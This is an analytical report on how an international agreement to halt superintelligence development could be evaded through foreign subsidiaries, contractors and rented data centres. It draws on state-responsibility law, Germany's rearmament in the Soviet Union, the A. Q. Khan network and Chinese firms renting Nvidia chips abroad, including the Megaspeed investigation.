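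The Non-Proliferation Treaty imposes different duties on nuclear-weapon states and other parties. Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states to help any non-nuclear-weapon state acquire nuclear weapons. The other parties promise not to make or receive these weapons, but they make no equally broad promise not to help others do so. Article III(2) binds all parties but covers nuclear material and specialised equipment, which they may supply to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes only if the material is under international safeguards. An AI agreement on this model would control chip sales but largely leave out research contracts. Scher and colleagues consider the promise in Article I too weak for superintelligence. Their draft also obliges parties to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures by other parties to prevent its development in non-party states.

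### When does a state answer for a private laboratory?

A government could cheat by working through a firm that looked private. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules for this case in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often treat them as a statement of existing law.

Under Article 8, a private person's conduct counts as the state's own if the person acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice had set a demanding test in *Nicaragua v. United States* in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but the court held that this did not make it responsible for all their acts. That would have required effective control of the operations in which the acts took place. The court did find that some of the support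 itself breached American obligations.

The same distinction would apply to AI research. If a party instructed a firm to run banned experiments in a non-party state, the experiments would count as the party's own. If the party only funded them, they probably would not, but the payment would breach Article VIII(4) of the draft treaty. Other parties could prove that violation by tracing the money, without showing who gave the orders.

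Under Article 16 of the Commission's articles, a state is responsible if it knowingly helps another state commit an internationally wrongful act, and if the act would also be wrongful had the helper done it. This covers a party that helps another party to cheat. It does not cover a party that helps a non-party, because a non-party that does the research breaks no obligation. Nor does it cover a non-party that helps a party to cheat, since the non-party could lawfully have done the research itself. The general law therefore does not cover offshoring to non-parties, and only a do-not-assist clause in the agreement would.

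### Which clause covers which route?

The clauses have different effects on a subsidiary, a contractor and a rented cluster in a non-party state. Reporting duties on firms could help a party enforce the clauses.

| Type of clause | Foreign subsidiary | Contract research firm | Rented foreign cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on research by entities within a party's jurisdiction | Does not cover the subsidiary; covers any part that the parent does at home | Does not cover the contractor | Covers the firm and its staff at home, but not the data centre |
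| Assistance ban on states alone | Covers government money and support | Covers government contracts | Covers government payments for the chips |
| Assistance ban that parties must also apply to private persons | Covers the parent's money, supervision and technology | Covers the client's contract and payments | Covers anyone in a party state who pays for or supports the work |
| Criminal law for nationals anywhere | Covers staff and directors who are nationals | Covers the contractor's staff who are nationals | Covers nationals who use the chips from any country |
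| Law based on ownership | Covers the subsidiary itself, though the host may object | Covers only a contractor that a party's firm owns | Covers only a provider that a party's firm owns |
| Ban on chip exports to non-parties | Limits new chips | Limits new chips | Limits the provider's new chips, but not those it has |

The ban on assistance matters most for contract research. A treaty that prohibited restricted research only within its parties' own territory would do almost nothing to stop that research from being contracted out abroad.

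### Would an assistance ban catch ordinary teaching and publishing?

A broad ban could affect people who do not want to help anyone evade an agreement. A lecturer might teach a method to a student who later joins a banned laboratory, and a paper on the internet is available to researchers in every non-party state. Article VIII(4) does not require that the helper know of the banned work or intend to assist it. The earlier version on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site was especially broad because its restricted research included any improvement to frontier methods that would make AI more capable or more efficient to develop or use.

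Scher and colleagues narrowed this in the later draft, which restricts those improvements to training methods that would significantly raise general capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computation needed. The draft permits and encourages work on applications such as drug discovery and climate modelling, and a technical body would answer researchers' questions about which work is restricted. The assistance clause would cover only the restricted research that this body classified as banned.

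Supporters can also point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids assistance "in any way". Universities still teach chemistry because the treaty makes work illegal based on its purpose. The comparison is imperfect because purpose is a less reliable guide in AI, where the same training method might both improve a medical model and bring superintelligence closer.

American export controls avoid much of the problem by exempting published information and fundamental research intended for publication. Copying that exemption in an AI agreement would open another route abroad, because a firm could publish a method and a foreign laboratory could use it, with no contract or payment to trace. Scher and colleagues suggest that domestic restrictions could begin with publication and funding. They also note that US law on restricting publication is unsettled. In 1979 the government sued to stop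 *The Progressive* from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such secrecy was constitutional.

Drafters could protect most ordinary teaching by forbidding help only when the helper knows of the banned work, and by exempting anything already public when the agreement takes effect. New discoveries about banned methods would need a stricter rule, since publishing them would make them available to every non-party at once. A scientist who made such a discovery in her own country would have to keep it secret, even if she had no foreign client and no wish to help one.

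## What do German rearmament and the A. Q. Khan network show about third-country routes?

The draft treaty's clauses on help abroad are still untested, but governments and firms have used third countries to get around older treaties. In the 1920s Germany moved military work forbidden by the Treaty of Versailles to countries the treaty did not bind. From the 1980s A. Q. Khan's network sold nuclear equipment made in more than a dozen countries, and the work was legal in some of them.

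### How Germany moved forbidden weapons work abroad

The Treaty of Versailles, which took effect in 1920, limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned German military aircraft, tanks, poison gas and submarines. Its drafters expected some evasion abroad, so Article 179 forbade Germany to send military missions to foreign countries and required it to stop its citizens from leaving to train foreign forces. But these duties bound only Germany. The Soviet Union had not signed the treaty and the Netherlands had been neutral in the war, so both could lawfully host work that Germany could not do at home. Allied inspectors could enter German factories and barracks but had no right of entry in the Soviet Union or the Netherlands.

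| Site | Years | What Germany gained |
|---|---|---|
| Flying school at Lipetsk, Soviet Union | 1925 to 1933 | About 120 fighter pilots, other aircrew and tests of new aircraft |
| Tank school at Kama, near Kazan, Soviet Union | 1929 to 1933 | A few dozen trained officers and trials of prototype tanks |
| Gas test site at Tomka, near Volsk, Soviet Union | 1928 to 1933 | Trials of ways to spread poison gas and protect troops from it |
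| Submarine design office IvS, The Hague, Netherlands | From 1922 | Submarine designs and a staff of experienced designers |

The Soviet sites depended on a bargain between two armies. Germany supplied instructors, equipment and money, while Soviet officers trained beside the Germans and studied their machines. A non-party state that hosted AI research could similarly ask for a copy of the results in return, which would help it build its own programme.

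IvS was an early case of the subsidiary route. Three German shipyards set it up as a Dutch company, and the German navy secretly helped fund it. IvS sold designs to Turkey, Spain and Finland, so foreign customers financed boats on which German engineers could test their ideas. One boat built in Finland was the prototype for Germany's Type II submarine. Germany commissioned its first Type II in June 1935, eleven days after Britain agreed to let Germany have submarines.

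On 3 December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* revealed that the German army was working with the Soviet Union on aircraft and munitions. The Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann raised the charges in the German parliament two weeks later, and the government fell the next day. But Lipetsk stayed open, and Kama and Tomka began work after the scandal. Britain and France wanted to reconcile with Germany, and the Allied inspectors left at the end of January 1927 as planned. In 1927 journalists also uncovered the navy's secret funds, including money for IvS. The officer in charge lost his post, but IvS continued to design submarines. The Soviet sites closed only in 1933, when relations worsened under Hitler, who soon rearmed openly at home.

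Germany brought home trained people and drawings, so the Allies had little to seize at a border. In that respect the case resembles offshored research more than arms smuggling. However, the foreign sites were small, and Germany built most of its new forces on its own soil after 1933. Historians disagree about how much time the foreign work had saved.

### How did Khan's buying network become a selling network?

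A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the form of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. The same machine can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. Khan learned the technology in the 1970s while working in the Netherlands on centrifuges for URENCO, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. *A review of Nuclear Black Markets* (Mian, 2007) cites a *Washington Post* report that Khan left in 1975 with lists of subcontractors and probably blueprints.

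The lists may have been as valuable as the blueprints, because Pakistan's industry could not make many of the parts. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) describes how Khan relied on foreign businessmen and suppliers, especially in Europe, to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. David Albright, a physicist, had earlier worked with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on inspections in Iraq.

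Khan and his suppliers then began to export the kind of equipment they had been buying for Pakistan. Pakistan was replacing its P1 centrifuges with a faster model, the P2, and had old machines to spare. Iran became the first major customer in 1987. In 1990 Khan offered Iraq centrifuges and a bomb design, but Iraqi officials feared a sting and later told inspectors that they had received nothing. North Korea and Libya were customers too.

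Much of the public information about the money comes from B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who organised many of the network's deals. He met Khan after winning contracts to sell air-conditioning equipment to Khan's laboratory. Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) reported Tahir's claim that he had shipped two containers of used centrifuges to Iran in 1994 or 1995. Iran paid about $3 million in cash, delivered in two briefcases.

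*Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* (Fitzpatrick, 2007) presents the findings of a dossier that Fitzpatrick edited for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute. It describes Khan as both an official and a businessman, with the balance changing from deal to deal. The Pakistani state authorised and paid for imports to its own programme, whereas the sales to Libya were almost entirely private. After his arrest, Khan claimed that he had acted alone, which many experts doubted. Christopher Clary, in a 2005 thesis quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, called the network the most severe loss of control over nuclear technology ever.

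### Who did which part of the work?

Over the years at least 30 foreign firms and middlemen did deals with Khan, according to Fitzpatrick. For the Libyan order, the network's largest, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) lists 13 countries from which companies or other bodies supplied parts and equipment. Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, explain that the network chose workshops according to the part it needed. It also looked for countries with capable industry but weak export laws or little knowledge of nuclear technology. Some of the most important steps were these:

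| Place | Part of the work | Gap in law or enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Designs, used centrifuges and advice | The government denied the trade and blocked investigations |
| Dubai, United Arab Emirates | Repackaging and onward shipment | The free zone had few meaningful controls on goods passing through |
| Malaysia | Stationary aluminium parts | No law covered the parts |
| Turkey | Motors and power supplies | The state enforced its export controls poorly |
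| South Africa | Equipment to move gas in and out of centrifuges | The state enforced its export controls poorly |
| Switzerland, Germany and Britain | Engineers, middlemen and machine tools | The law was stricter, but suppliers were misled about end use or sold unlisted goods |
| Spain and Italy | Machine tools and a furnace for a workshop in Libya | Some of the equipment was not on control lists |
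| Singapore | Aluminium from a German firm's subsidiary | The metal was not controlled |

Turkey and South Africa belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), a group of states that coordinate their export controls. Their membership helped the Khan network, because other members sent goods to companies in the two countries with almost no checks on how the goods would be used. An AI agreement could create the same weakness if it let chips move freely among parties and one party enforced the rules badly.

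The Malaysian workshop is the closest parallel to a contract research firm. Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE) had about 30 permanent staff at Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur. Tahir had planned in 2001 to make the parts in Turkey, but he changed his mind and presented the order to SCOPE as a job for the oil and gas industry. He placed a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, in the factory as a consultant. Tinner took back the drawings when the staff finished each part, and he erased the copies on the factory's computers. He told the staff he was protecting trade secrets.

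SCOPE made 14 kinds of part and sent them to a Dubai trading company in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. The order was worth about 13 million ringgit, or $3.4 million at the fixed exchange rate of the time. Police found no document showing that SCOPE had shipped anything to Libya, and the company's own records showed an ordinary customer in Dubai.

The Inspector General of Police concluded that SCOPE's managers did not know what they were making. Malaysia's own nuclear experts could not confirm from photographs that the parts belonged to a centrifuge, which supports his conclusion. But his account relies heavily on Tahir's statements. The investigation was also politically awkward because the prime minister's son was, according to VOA, the major shareholder in SCOPE's parent group. Albright and Hinderstein also thought the owners seemed unaware, but they drew on the same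 police investigation.

Even if the managers had known, they might have committed no crime, because Malaysia's Atomic Energy Licensing Act did not cover the parts. Article III(2) of the Non-Proliferation Treaty covers specially designed equipment, although the Inspector General argued that the treaty regulated only nuclear material and not equipment such as centrifuge parts. But the treaty bound the Malaysian state, which had not made this duty binding on companies through its own law. The draft AI treaty's assistance clause would leave the same gap, because it is also addressed to states.

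The Inspector General said that most of the people involved came from European countries with stricter obligations. He added that the German-owned supplier should have reported the sale if the aluminium was a controlled item. Dividing the work among countries gave each government a reason to think another should have acted.

### What did Libya order, and what did it receive?

Libya's dealings with Khan began much earlier than police first believed. Tahir, a central organiser of the network, recalled that Libya made contact in 1997, but the IAEA dates Khan's first meeting with a senior Libyan official to January 1984. Khan offered to sell centrifuge technology then, but Libya decided that it lacked the skills and resources. The two sides reached a deal around 1991, but a UN embargo the next year helped prevent its completion, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai. Tahir had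 missed or concealed these early contacts, and the IAEA learned of them only in 2007, from other members of the network.

In 1997 Libya received 20 assembled P1 centrifuges and parts for 200 more. It received two P2 centrifuges in September 2000, then ordered 5,000 and later raised the order to 10,000. A plant of that size could have produced enough uranium for roughly ten nuclear weapons a year, according to Albright and Hinderstein. Each P2 has about 100 different components, so the order required about a million parts.

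The new centrifuge parts started to arrive in Libya in large quantities in December 2002, but the rotors never came, and a centrifuge cannot work without them. Tradefin, a South African engineering firm, had tried to make rotors and failed. The network could find many workshops to make simple parts, but the hardest part to make still delayed the whole plant. In AI research, advanced chips are the hardest thing to make, but a client that offshores its work doesn't need to make them if it can rent chips that a provider has already installed.

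Libya also received documents on how to design and manufacture a nuclear weapon in late 2001 or early 2002. Libya said it never acted on them, and the IAEA found no sign of work on a weapon.

### Why did governments watch for 25 years before they acted?

American and other intelligence services had watched Khan closely since the late 1970s. By 2000 American intelligence had at least partly penetrated the network, and early in 2003 Britain and the United States decided to shut it down. They chose to seize a shipment on the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound from Dubai to Libya. They had the ship diverted to Taranto, Italy, with German and Italian help.

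On 4 October 2003 the authorities there removed five containers of centrifuge parts in wooden boxes that carried SCOPE's logo. The Inspector General of Police listed nine kinds of part, totalling 25,442 pieces, about 2.5% of the million that the order required. In December Libya announced that it would give up its weapons programme. The seizure was direct evidence of secret enrichment work, but it cannot have been the only cause of that decision, because Libya had already opened secret talks with Britain and the United States in March.

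Albright and Hinderstein give several reasons for the long delay. The United States had other priorities in its relations with Pakistan, had incomplete information about the network, and would not or could not show Pakistan enough evidence to overcome repeated denials. Pakistan's government also feared that moving against Khan would disrupt its own weapons programme. In early 2004 Powell, the US Secretary of State, told President Musharraf that the United States was about to make its information public, and Khan was in custody soon afterwards.

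Opinions of the intelligence work differ. A 2004 British official review, excerpted in The Independent, called the uncovering and dismantling of the network "a remarkable tribute". Albright and Hinderstein stress that Khan traded for more than two decades while intelligence services missed or neglected many clues. They think Iran would probably have been unable to enrich uranium with centrifuges without his help. The two judgements are compatible, since the services did well in the end, but only after much of the damage had happened.

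Watching the network gave intelligence agencies time to learn who was involved, but their knowledge was still incomplete. Nobody intercepted the centrifuge parts from Turkey that were also on the *BBC China*. They reached Libya, which later handed them over. Tahir claimed that another Turkish shipment, of electrical equipment, passed through Dubai to Libya two weeks after the seizure. Albright and Hinderstein suspect that news of the seizure came out too early and prompted some members of the network to destroy evidence.

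### What did the prosecutions achieve?

The prosecutions put few people in prison for long. Fitzpatrick (2007), in *Nuclear Black Markets*, told the US Congress that investigators had publicly identified about 40 of Khan's associates and that only a handful were in prison. He said the network had broken no law in some of the countries where it operated. Elsewhere, prosecutors struggled to turn intelligence reports into evidence a court would accept.

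Pakistan gave Khan a conditional pardon and prosecuted nobody. It passed on some information but did not let foreign investigators question him in person. A court ended his house arrest in 2009. Malaysia held Tahir without trial from 2004 to 2008. A South African court gave a suspended sentence in 2007 to Gerhard Wisser, an engineer who helped make equipment for Libya. A German court sentenced the middleman Gotthard Lerch to five and a half years in 2008. The Swiss case against Urs Tinner, his brother and his father ended in 2012 with sentences that sent none of them back to prison. The Tinners had worked with the CIA, and the Swiss government had destroyed many of the files because they contained weapons designs.

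Exposure did more than punishment to break up the Khan network. Fitzpatrick reported that investigators were confident nobody they had identified was still in the business, though they were less sure about associates who had escaped attention. An AI agreement could similarly break up an offshore project by naming its sponsors, even if few courts convicted them. But light sentences like those in the Khan case would do little to deter the next contractor, especially in a country where the work is legal.

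### What has Resolution 1540 changed?

The UN Security Council responded to the export-law gap in April 2004 with Resolution 1540. It requires every state to make it a crime for private persons to acquire or spread nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to maintain effective controls on exports, transit and related finance. It also applies to states that had stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes it the clearest example of a rule on dangerous technology that binds states without their individual consent.

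Fitzpatrick called implementation in the first three years "feeble". He found that many countries still had no law on nuclear-related trade, even more had not put controls into practice, and only a handful investigated thoroughly and imposed strict penalties. The Council had not set common control lists or created a way to verify compliance. Formal compliance has improved since then. Nearly all UN members have reported on their measures at least once. The United Arab Emirates passed an export control law in 2007, and Malaysia passed its Strategic Trade Act in 2010, seven years after the *BBC China* seizure.

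A similar resolution on AI would close the gap that protected SCOPE, because it would require every state to forbid private firms to do restricted research. It would do less to stop government projects. Resolution 1540 concerns "non-state actors", which it defines as people and bodies acting without a state's lawful authority. A modern Lipetsk, run by one government with the permission of another, would fall outside that definition. Any of the Council's five permanent members could also veto a resolution that threatened its own research.

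### Can states intercept the goods on the way?

President Bush launched the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) in May 2003. It has no treaty, headquarters or budget of its own. Participating states agree to use their existing powers to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related materials. The importance of such powers had become clear in December 2002, when Spanish forces boarded a ship carrying North Korean Scud missiles to Yemen but had to release it because no law forbade the delivery.

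More than 100 states now endorse the initiative, but China does not. Its record is hard to judge because governments keep many operations secret, partly to protect investigations. Even its best-known success, the seizure of the *BBC China*'s cargo, is disputed. Albright and Hinderstein credit the PSI, but John Wolf, then in charge of non-proliferation at the US State Department, later described the seizure as a separate operation. Either way, it depended on good intelligence and cooperative governments, and it took place in port, where Italy already had authority.

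States have weaker powers on the high seas. In 2005 they agreed to amend a convention on maritime safety so that they could board one another's ships to look for weapons cargo, with the consent of the state where the ship is registered. The amendment took effect in 2010, but only for states that ratify it. An AI agreement could use similar arrangements against smuggled chips, but they would not help against a researcher who logs in to a foreign cluster from home.

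### Would a catch-all control have stopped SCOPE?

Export laws normally cover goods named on lists, so a buyer can ask for goods that fall just outside them. Catch-all controls let a government block exports of unlisted goods that might be meant for a weapons programme. The United States and several other countries already had such controls when the Nuclear Suppliers Group decided in May 2004 that all its members should adopt them.

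The SCOPE case is a hard test for the controls because they depend on what somebody knows. A catch-all rule that applied only when an exporter was suspicious would not have applied if SCOPE's staff believed Tinner. An AI treaty that forbade only knowing assistance would likewise excuse a contractor who never asked what an experiment was for.

Governments can fill part of that gap by telling exporters or other governments what they know. Britain and the United States did not do so in time. Their officers first met the head of Malaysia's Special Branch on 10 November 2003, five weeks after the seizure and about three months after SCOPE's last shipment. Malaysia could have acted on an earlier warning only if it had a law to apply, and the warning might also have alerted the network.

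Catch-all controls also have gaps. In 2007 Fitzpatrick found that too many countries exempted goods in transit or in free-trade zones, an exemption that would have covered much of the Dubai trade. He also found that too few controlled "intangible" transfers, such as designs sent by email, or the financial and transport services behind a sale. The European Union has since tightened its rules, and its 2021 dual-use regulation also covers technical assistance for weapons programmes. An AI agreement would need similarly broad controls from the start, because the useful exports would be instructions, code and computing time.

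### How far does the comparison with AI research hold?

Khan's customers wanted equipment that they could install at home. Libya had successfully tested a single P1 centrifuge by October 2000, but when it moved the equipment in April 2002, it had not completed any of its cascades, the linked groups of centrifuges that enrich uranium. A party that offshores AI research would have an easier task, because it would buy a service and leave the equipment abroad. It would need the skill to use the experimental results, but would not have to build or run the laboratory.

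Another part of Libya's programme, arranged through a different intermediary, comes closer to contract research. In 1986 engineers at a private company produced detailed designs for four nuclear facilities, including a small plant to separate plutonium. The engineers told the IAEA they knew that the work was secret and that the facilities had to suit a hot, dry climate, but did not know who the client was. The designs reached Libya on microfiche, without an export licence, and inspectors did not see them until December 2006. The set appeared to be incomplete, and Libya never built the facilities. Still, the case shows that a contractor's staff can do forbidden design work and be unable to name the client when inspectors find them.

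Code gives investigators much less to intercept, photograph and count than physical goods did. Customs officers cannot open an encrypted remote session as they opened the containers at Taranto, and if they seize a drive, the sender may have another copy. Khan's network was already moving toward electronic files. The IAEA noticed that much of the network's sensitive information was in electronic form, and Albright and Hinderstein regard its library of designs and manufacturing manuals as the key to its success. They warn that surviving copies could form the core of a new network.

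AI research is easier to detect than SCOPE's work in one respect, because it needs a cluster. SCOPE worked with ordinary metal and looked like any other machine shop. Only a few firms design and make advanced chips, so the parties know where to start looking for them, although intermediaries can obscure the trail. American officials have raised this concern about the Singapore data-centre firm Megaspeed. A cluster also stays in one place and draws power for as long as the work lasts. These signs are clearest at big sites, but a thousand H100s would fit inside an ordinary commercial data centre. Inspectors who got in and counted the chips would face the same problem that Malaysia's nuclear experts had with the photographs, because the same hardware has many lawful uses.

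People can also expose work done through third countries. Political opponents and journalists exposed Germany's work, and members of Khan's network later corrected Tahir's account. Automating research would reduce the number of people who could talk. An AI agent has no passport or career that an investigator could readily use as leverage, and no conscience to readily appeal to, though it may leave records that a human researcher would not.

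An AI evader's greatest advantage over these earlier programmes is speed. Germany spent eight years at Lipetsk, and Libya still had no working enrichment plant almost two decades after Khan's first offer. Governments could therefore watch Khan's network for years and still stop Libya from getting a bomb. A thousand H100s could complete a training run at the draft treaty's banned level in 29 days. If intelligence services waited a year to identify everyone involved, the evader could complete a dozen such runs.

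## How have AI developers used foreign data centres to get around chip controls?

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese developers then rented the same chips in Malaysia, Indonesia and other countries where American companies could still sell them. This is the closest recorded case to offshored AI research, although the developers were avoiding a foreign government's export controls and no treaty bound them.

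News coverage often conflates chip rental with smuggling and licensed sales. A developer that rents a chip uses it over a network while the chip stays abroad. A smuggler brings the chip into China without the required US licence. In a licensed sale, the US government approves a Chinese buyer, who imports the chip openly.

### Why was renting generally lawful?

American controls applied when a chip crossed a border or changed hands, so they did not cover renting remote access to chips in foreign data centres. The US government allowed these rentals for years, according to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*.

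The rules were stricter for buying chips than for renting them. A Chinese developer's subsidiary in Singapore could rent chips in Malaysia, but it needed a licence to buy them because its parent was Chinese. The developer therefore needed a non-Chinese provider. ABS News Service's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025), a copy of a New York Times investigation, adds that remote service to China could still be unlawful if the provider acted on behalf of a Chinese company. It is hard to tell whether a provider is doing so when it buys chips in its own name but a single Chinese customer has paid for them in advance. The November 2026 rule now restricts large rentals.

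### Who rented, and through which companies?

In June 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia that March with hard drives holding 80 terabytes of training data. Their employer had rented a fairly small cluster there, with about 300 servers containing Nvidia chips, or 2,400 chips if each server held the usual eight. The company first rented through a subsidiary in Singapore. When the data centre asked for a different arrangement, the company set up a Malaysian subsidiary with local directors and rented through that. The engineers later took home several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's weights. A customs officer might have found the drives on the way out, but the company could have sent the results home over a network.

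In November 2025 the same newspaper reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Jakarta. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat owned the chips and had bought them from Aivres, a company in California. Aivres's Chinese parent, Inspur, was on an American trade blacklist, but Aivres could still buy from Nvidia because, as an American company, it was not covered by the blacklisting.

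The largest Chinese developers have also rented chips abroad. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, cited press accounts of Alibaba and ByteDance training models on Nvidia chips overseas. Tencent has leased 100,000 chips from Oracle. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* mentions a Malaysian data centre called A201, which is due to open in 2027 and expected to serve a Chinese technology company. These accounts identify customers and chips but give little information about the customers' research.

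### How did Megaspeed grow so quickly?

The best-documented provider is Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. It began as the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company whose owners include the Chinese central government. In early 2023, five months after the first chip controls, 7Road sold the business to a company controlled by Alice Huang, Megaspeed's founder. *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), Thairath Online's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Huang sold it that November to a Singaporean shell company. Four days later, Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner. At the end of the year, Megaspeed held only $5.7 million in cash.

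Megaspeed's main customer was the Chinese group Alibaba, which set up a Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, in July 2023. Apex signed a service agreement with Megaspeed on 8 January 2024. A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the purpose was to rent AI computing power. On 18 June Apex made a prepayment of up to $474 million, secured on Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. The security included computer equipment and intellectual property, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*.

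The full sum may have been much larger. An unnamed source quoted in The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* put Apex's prepayments to Megaspeed and other companies at about $4.2 billion. Megaspeed has never disclosed how it financed its purchases.

Small cloud providers commonly work this way because they prefer not to buy chips until a customer has committed to renting them. A customer's money can therefore fund an offshore cluster that did not exist when the contract was signed. The pledge also gave Apex a claim on Speedmatrix's equipment if Megaspeed failed to deliver, without Apex having to own shares in Megaspeed. Nvidia's compliance team checked the shareholders and reported that none were Chinese, but such a check would not reveal how much influence a customer had as a creditor.

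The chips arrived almost at once. Indonesian customs recorded 60 servers with H200 chips on 12 June 2024, and 30 servers with H800 chips entered Malaysia on 21 June. Megaspeed bought $1 billion of Nvidia technology within three months, mostly through Aivres. By November 2025 it had imported about 136,000 chips, more than half of them Blackwells. They were worth $4.6 billion, about 800 times the cash Megaspeed held at the end of 2023. If Megaspeed had linked all the chips and each had only matched an H100, they could have reached the draft treaty's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in about five hours.

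### What did investigators suspect, and what did they find?

Commerce officials opened an investigation in 2024. They suspected that some of Megaspeed's chips had gone on to China, which would be smuggling whether or not the rentals were legal. They also suspected that Megaspeed was really a Chinese company, which would make its purchases illegal even if every chip stayed in Malaysia.

The public evidence on both points is inconclusive. Bloomberg found a mismatch between the number of chips Megaspeed had imported and the data centres it had to house them, but no clear evidence of illegal transfers. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, describes a network of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. Nvidia said it had visited the sites several times and accounted for all the chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and, according to NDTV Profit's *US Commerce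 Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*, says inspections by Nvidia and by the American and Malaysian authorities found no violations.

The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) sets out the official timeline. Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June they inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month, for reasons the government has not explained. But in October, Nvidia told The New York Times that its staff had visited that week and that Megaspeed was running "a small commercial cloud" within the rules.

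In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel emailed the investigators to ask for a meeting about the case, saying that the head of export controls at Commerce had authorised the contact. The investigators refused. They had not ruled out Nvidia as a subject, and some feared the approach could compromise their work. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to suspend its inquiry and took over the case late that year as a criminal investigation. NDTV Profit stresses that the sequence does not prove that Nvidia's email caused the transfer or won the company favourable treatment. Nvidia said it had contacted officials to provide information and seek guidance.

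The transfer may still have caused a delay. Commerce can restrict a company without proving a crime by adding it to the Entity List, a blacklist of companies that need a licence to receive American technology. IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm* reports that other agencies proposed listing Megaspeed and that Commerce did not act. El País' *EE.UU. abre una causa penal contra Megaspeed* reports that the Treasury had pressed for a listing for months. Trade diplomacy may also explain the delay. Commerce listed no companies between October 2025 and November 2026, and Reuters reported that the department had held back more than 100 names to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

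The case gained publicity in late October 2026, when The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered Alice Huang a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He later acknowledged an affair, and China called the spying allegation groundless. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how the scandal drew criticism from both parties over enforcement. On 23 November, 25 days after the first report, Commerce added Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies to the Entity List. The Justice Department had announced no charges against Megaspeed.

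Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips. Commerce had cited a "significant risk" of diversion but no specific violation. *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes an analyst who objected that Washington was punishing presumed risks and not proven offences. A listing allows a government to act before it has evidence that would hold up in court, but it can also harm an innocent company.

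Experts disagree about how much the listing will change. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, said it would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips. Most of those chips are made in Taiwan, and Commerce left out a designation that would have extended the listing to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says, however, that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced chips, and that officials will now reject Megaspeed's licence applications by default. Either way, the listing does not take away the chips Megaspeed already has.

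### How large are rental, smuggling and licensed sales?

| | Rental | Smuggling | Licensed H200 sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chip is used | A third country | China | China |
| Position in US law before November 2026 | Generally treated as lawful, though BIS now disputes this | Illegal | Lawful for approved buyers |
| Best figure | No reliable total; Megaspeed imported 136,000 chips and rented much of its capacity to Alibaba | About 660,000 H100-equivalents to the end of 2025 | Nearly 880,000 chips approved by May 2026, none of them shipped by then |

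Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled (90% range). Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, close to the bottom of the range, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. The median estimate would be roughly a third of China's computing capacity. A study by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

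Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares Chinese and Malaysian trade statistics for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, although customs errors could explain some of it. C4ADS searched for individual shipments over a slightly longer period and found 50, worth $13.4 million in total. If Epoch AI's estimate is even roughly right, shipment records capture very little of the trade.

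A single criminal case can be far bigger. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) describes a network accused of smuggling at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips out of the United States. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) reports suspicions that a Thai company helped divert billions of dollars' worth of servers.

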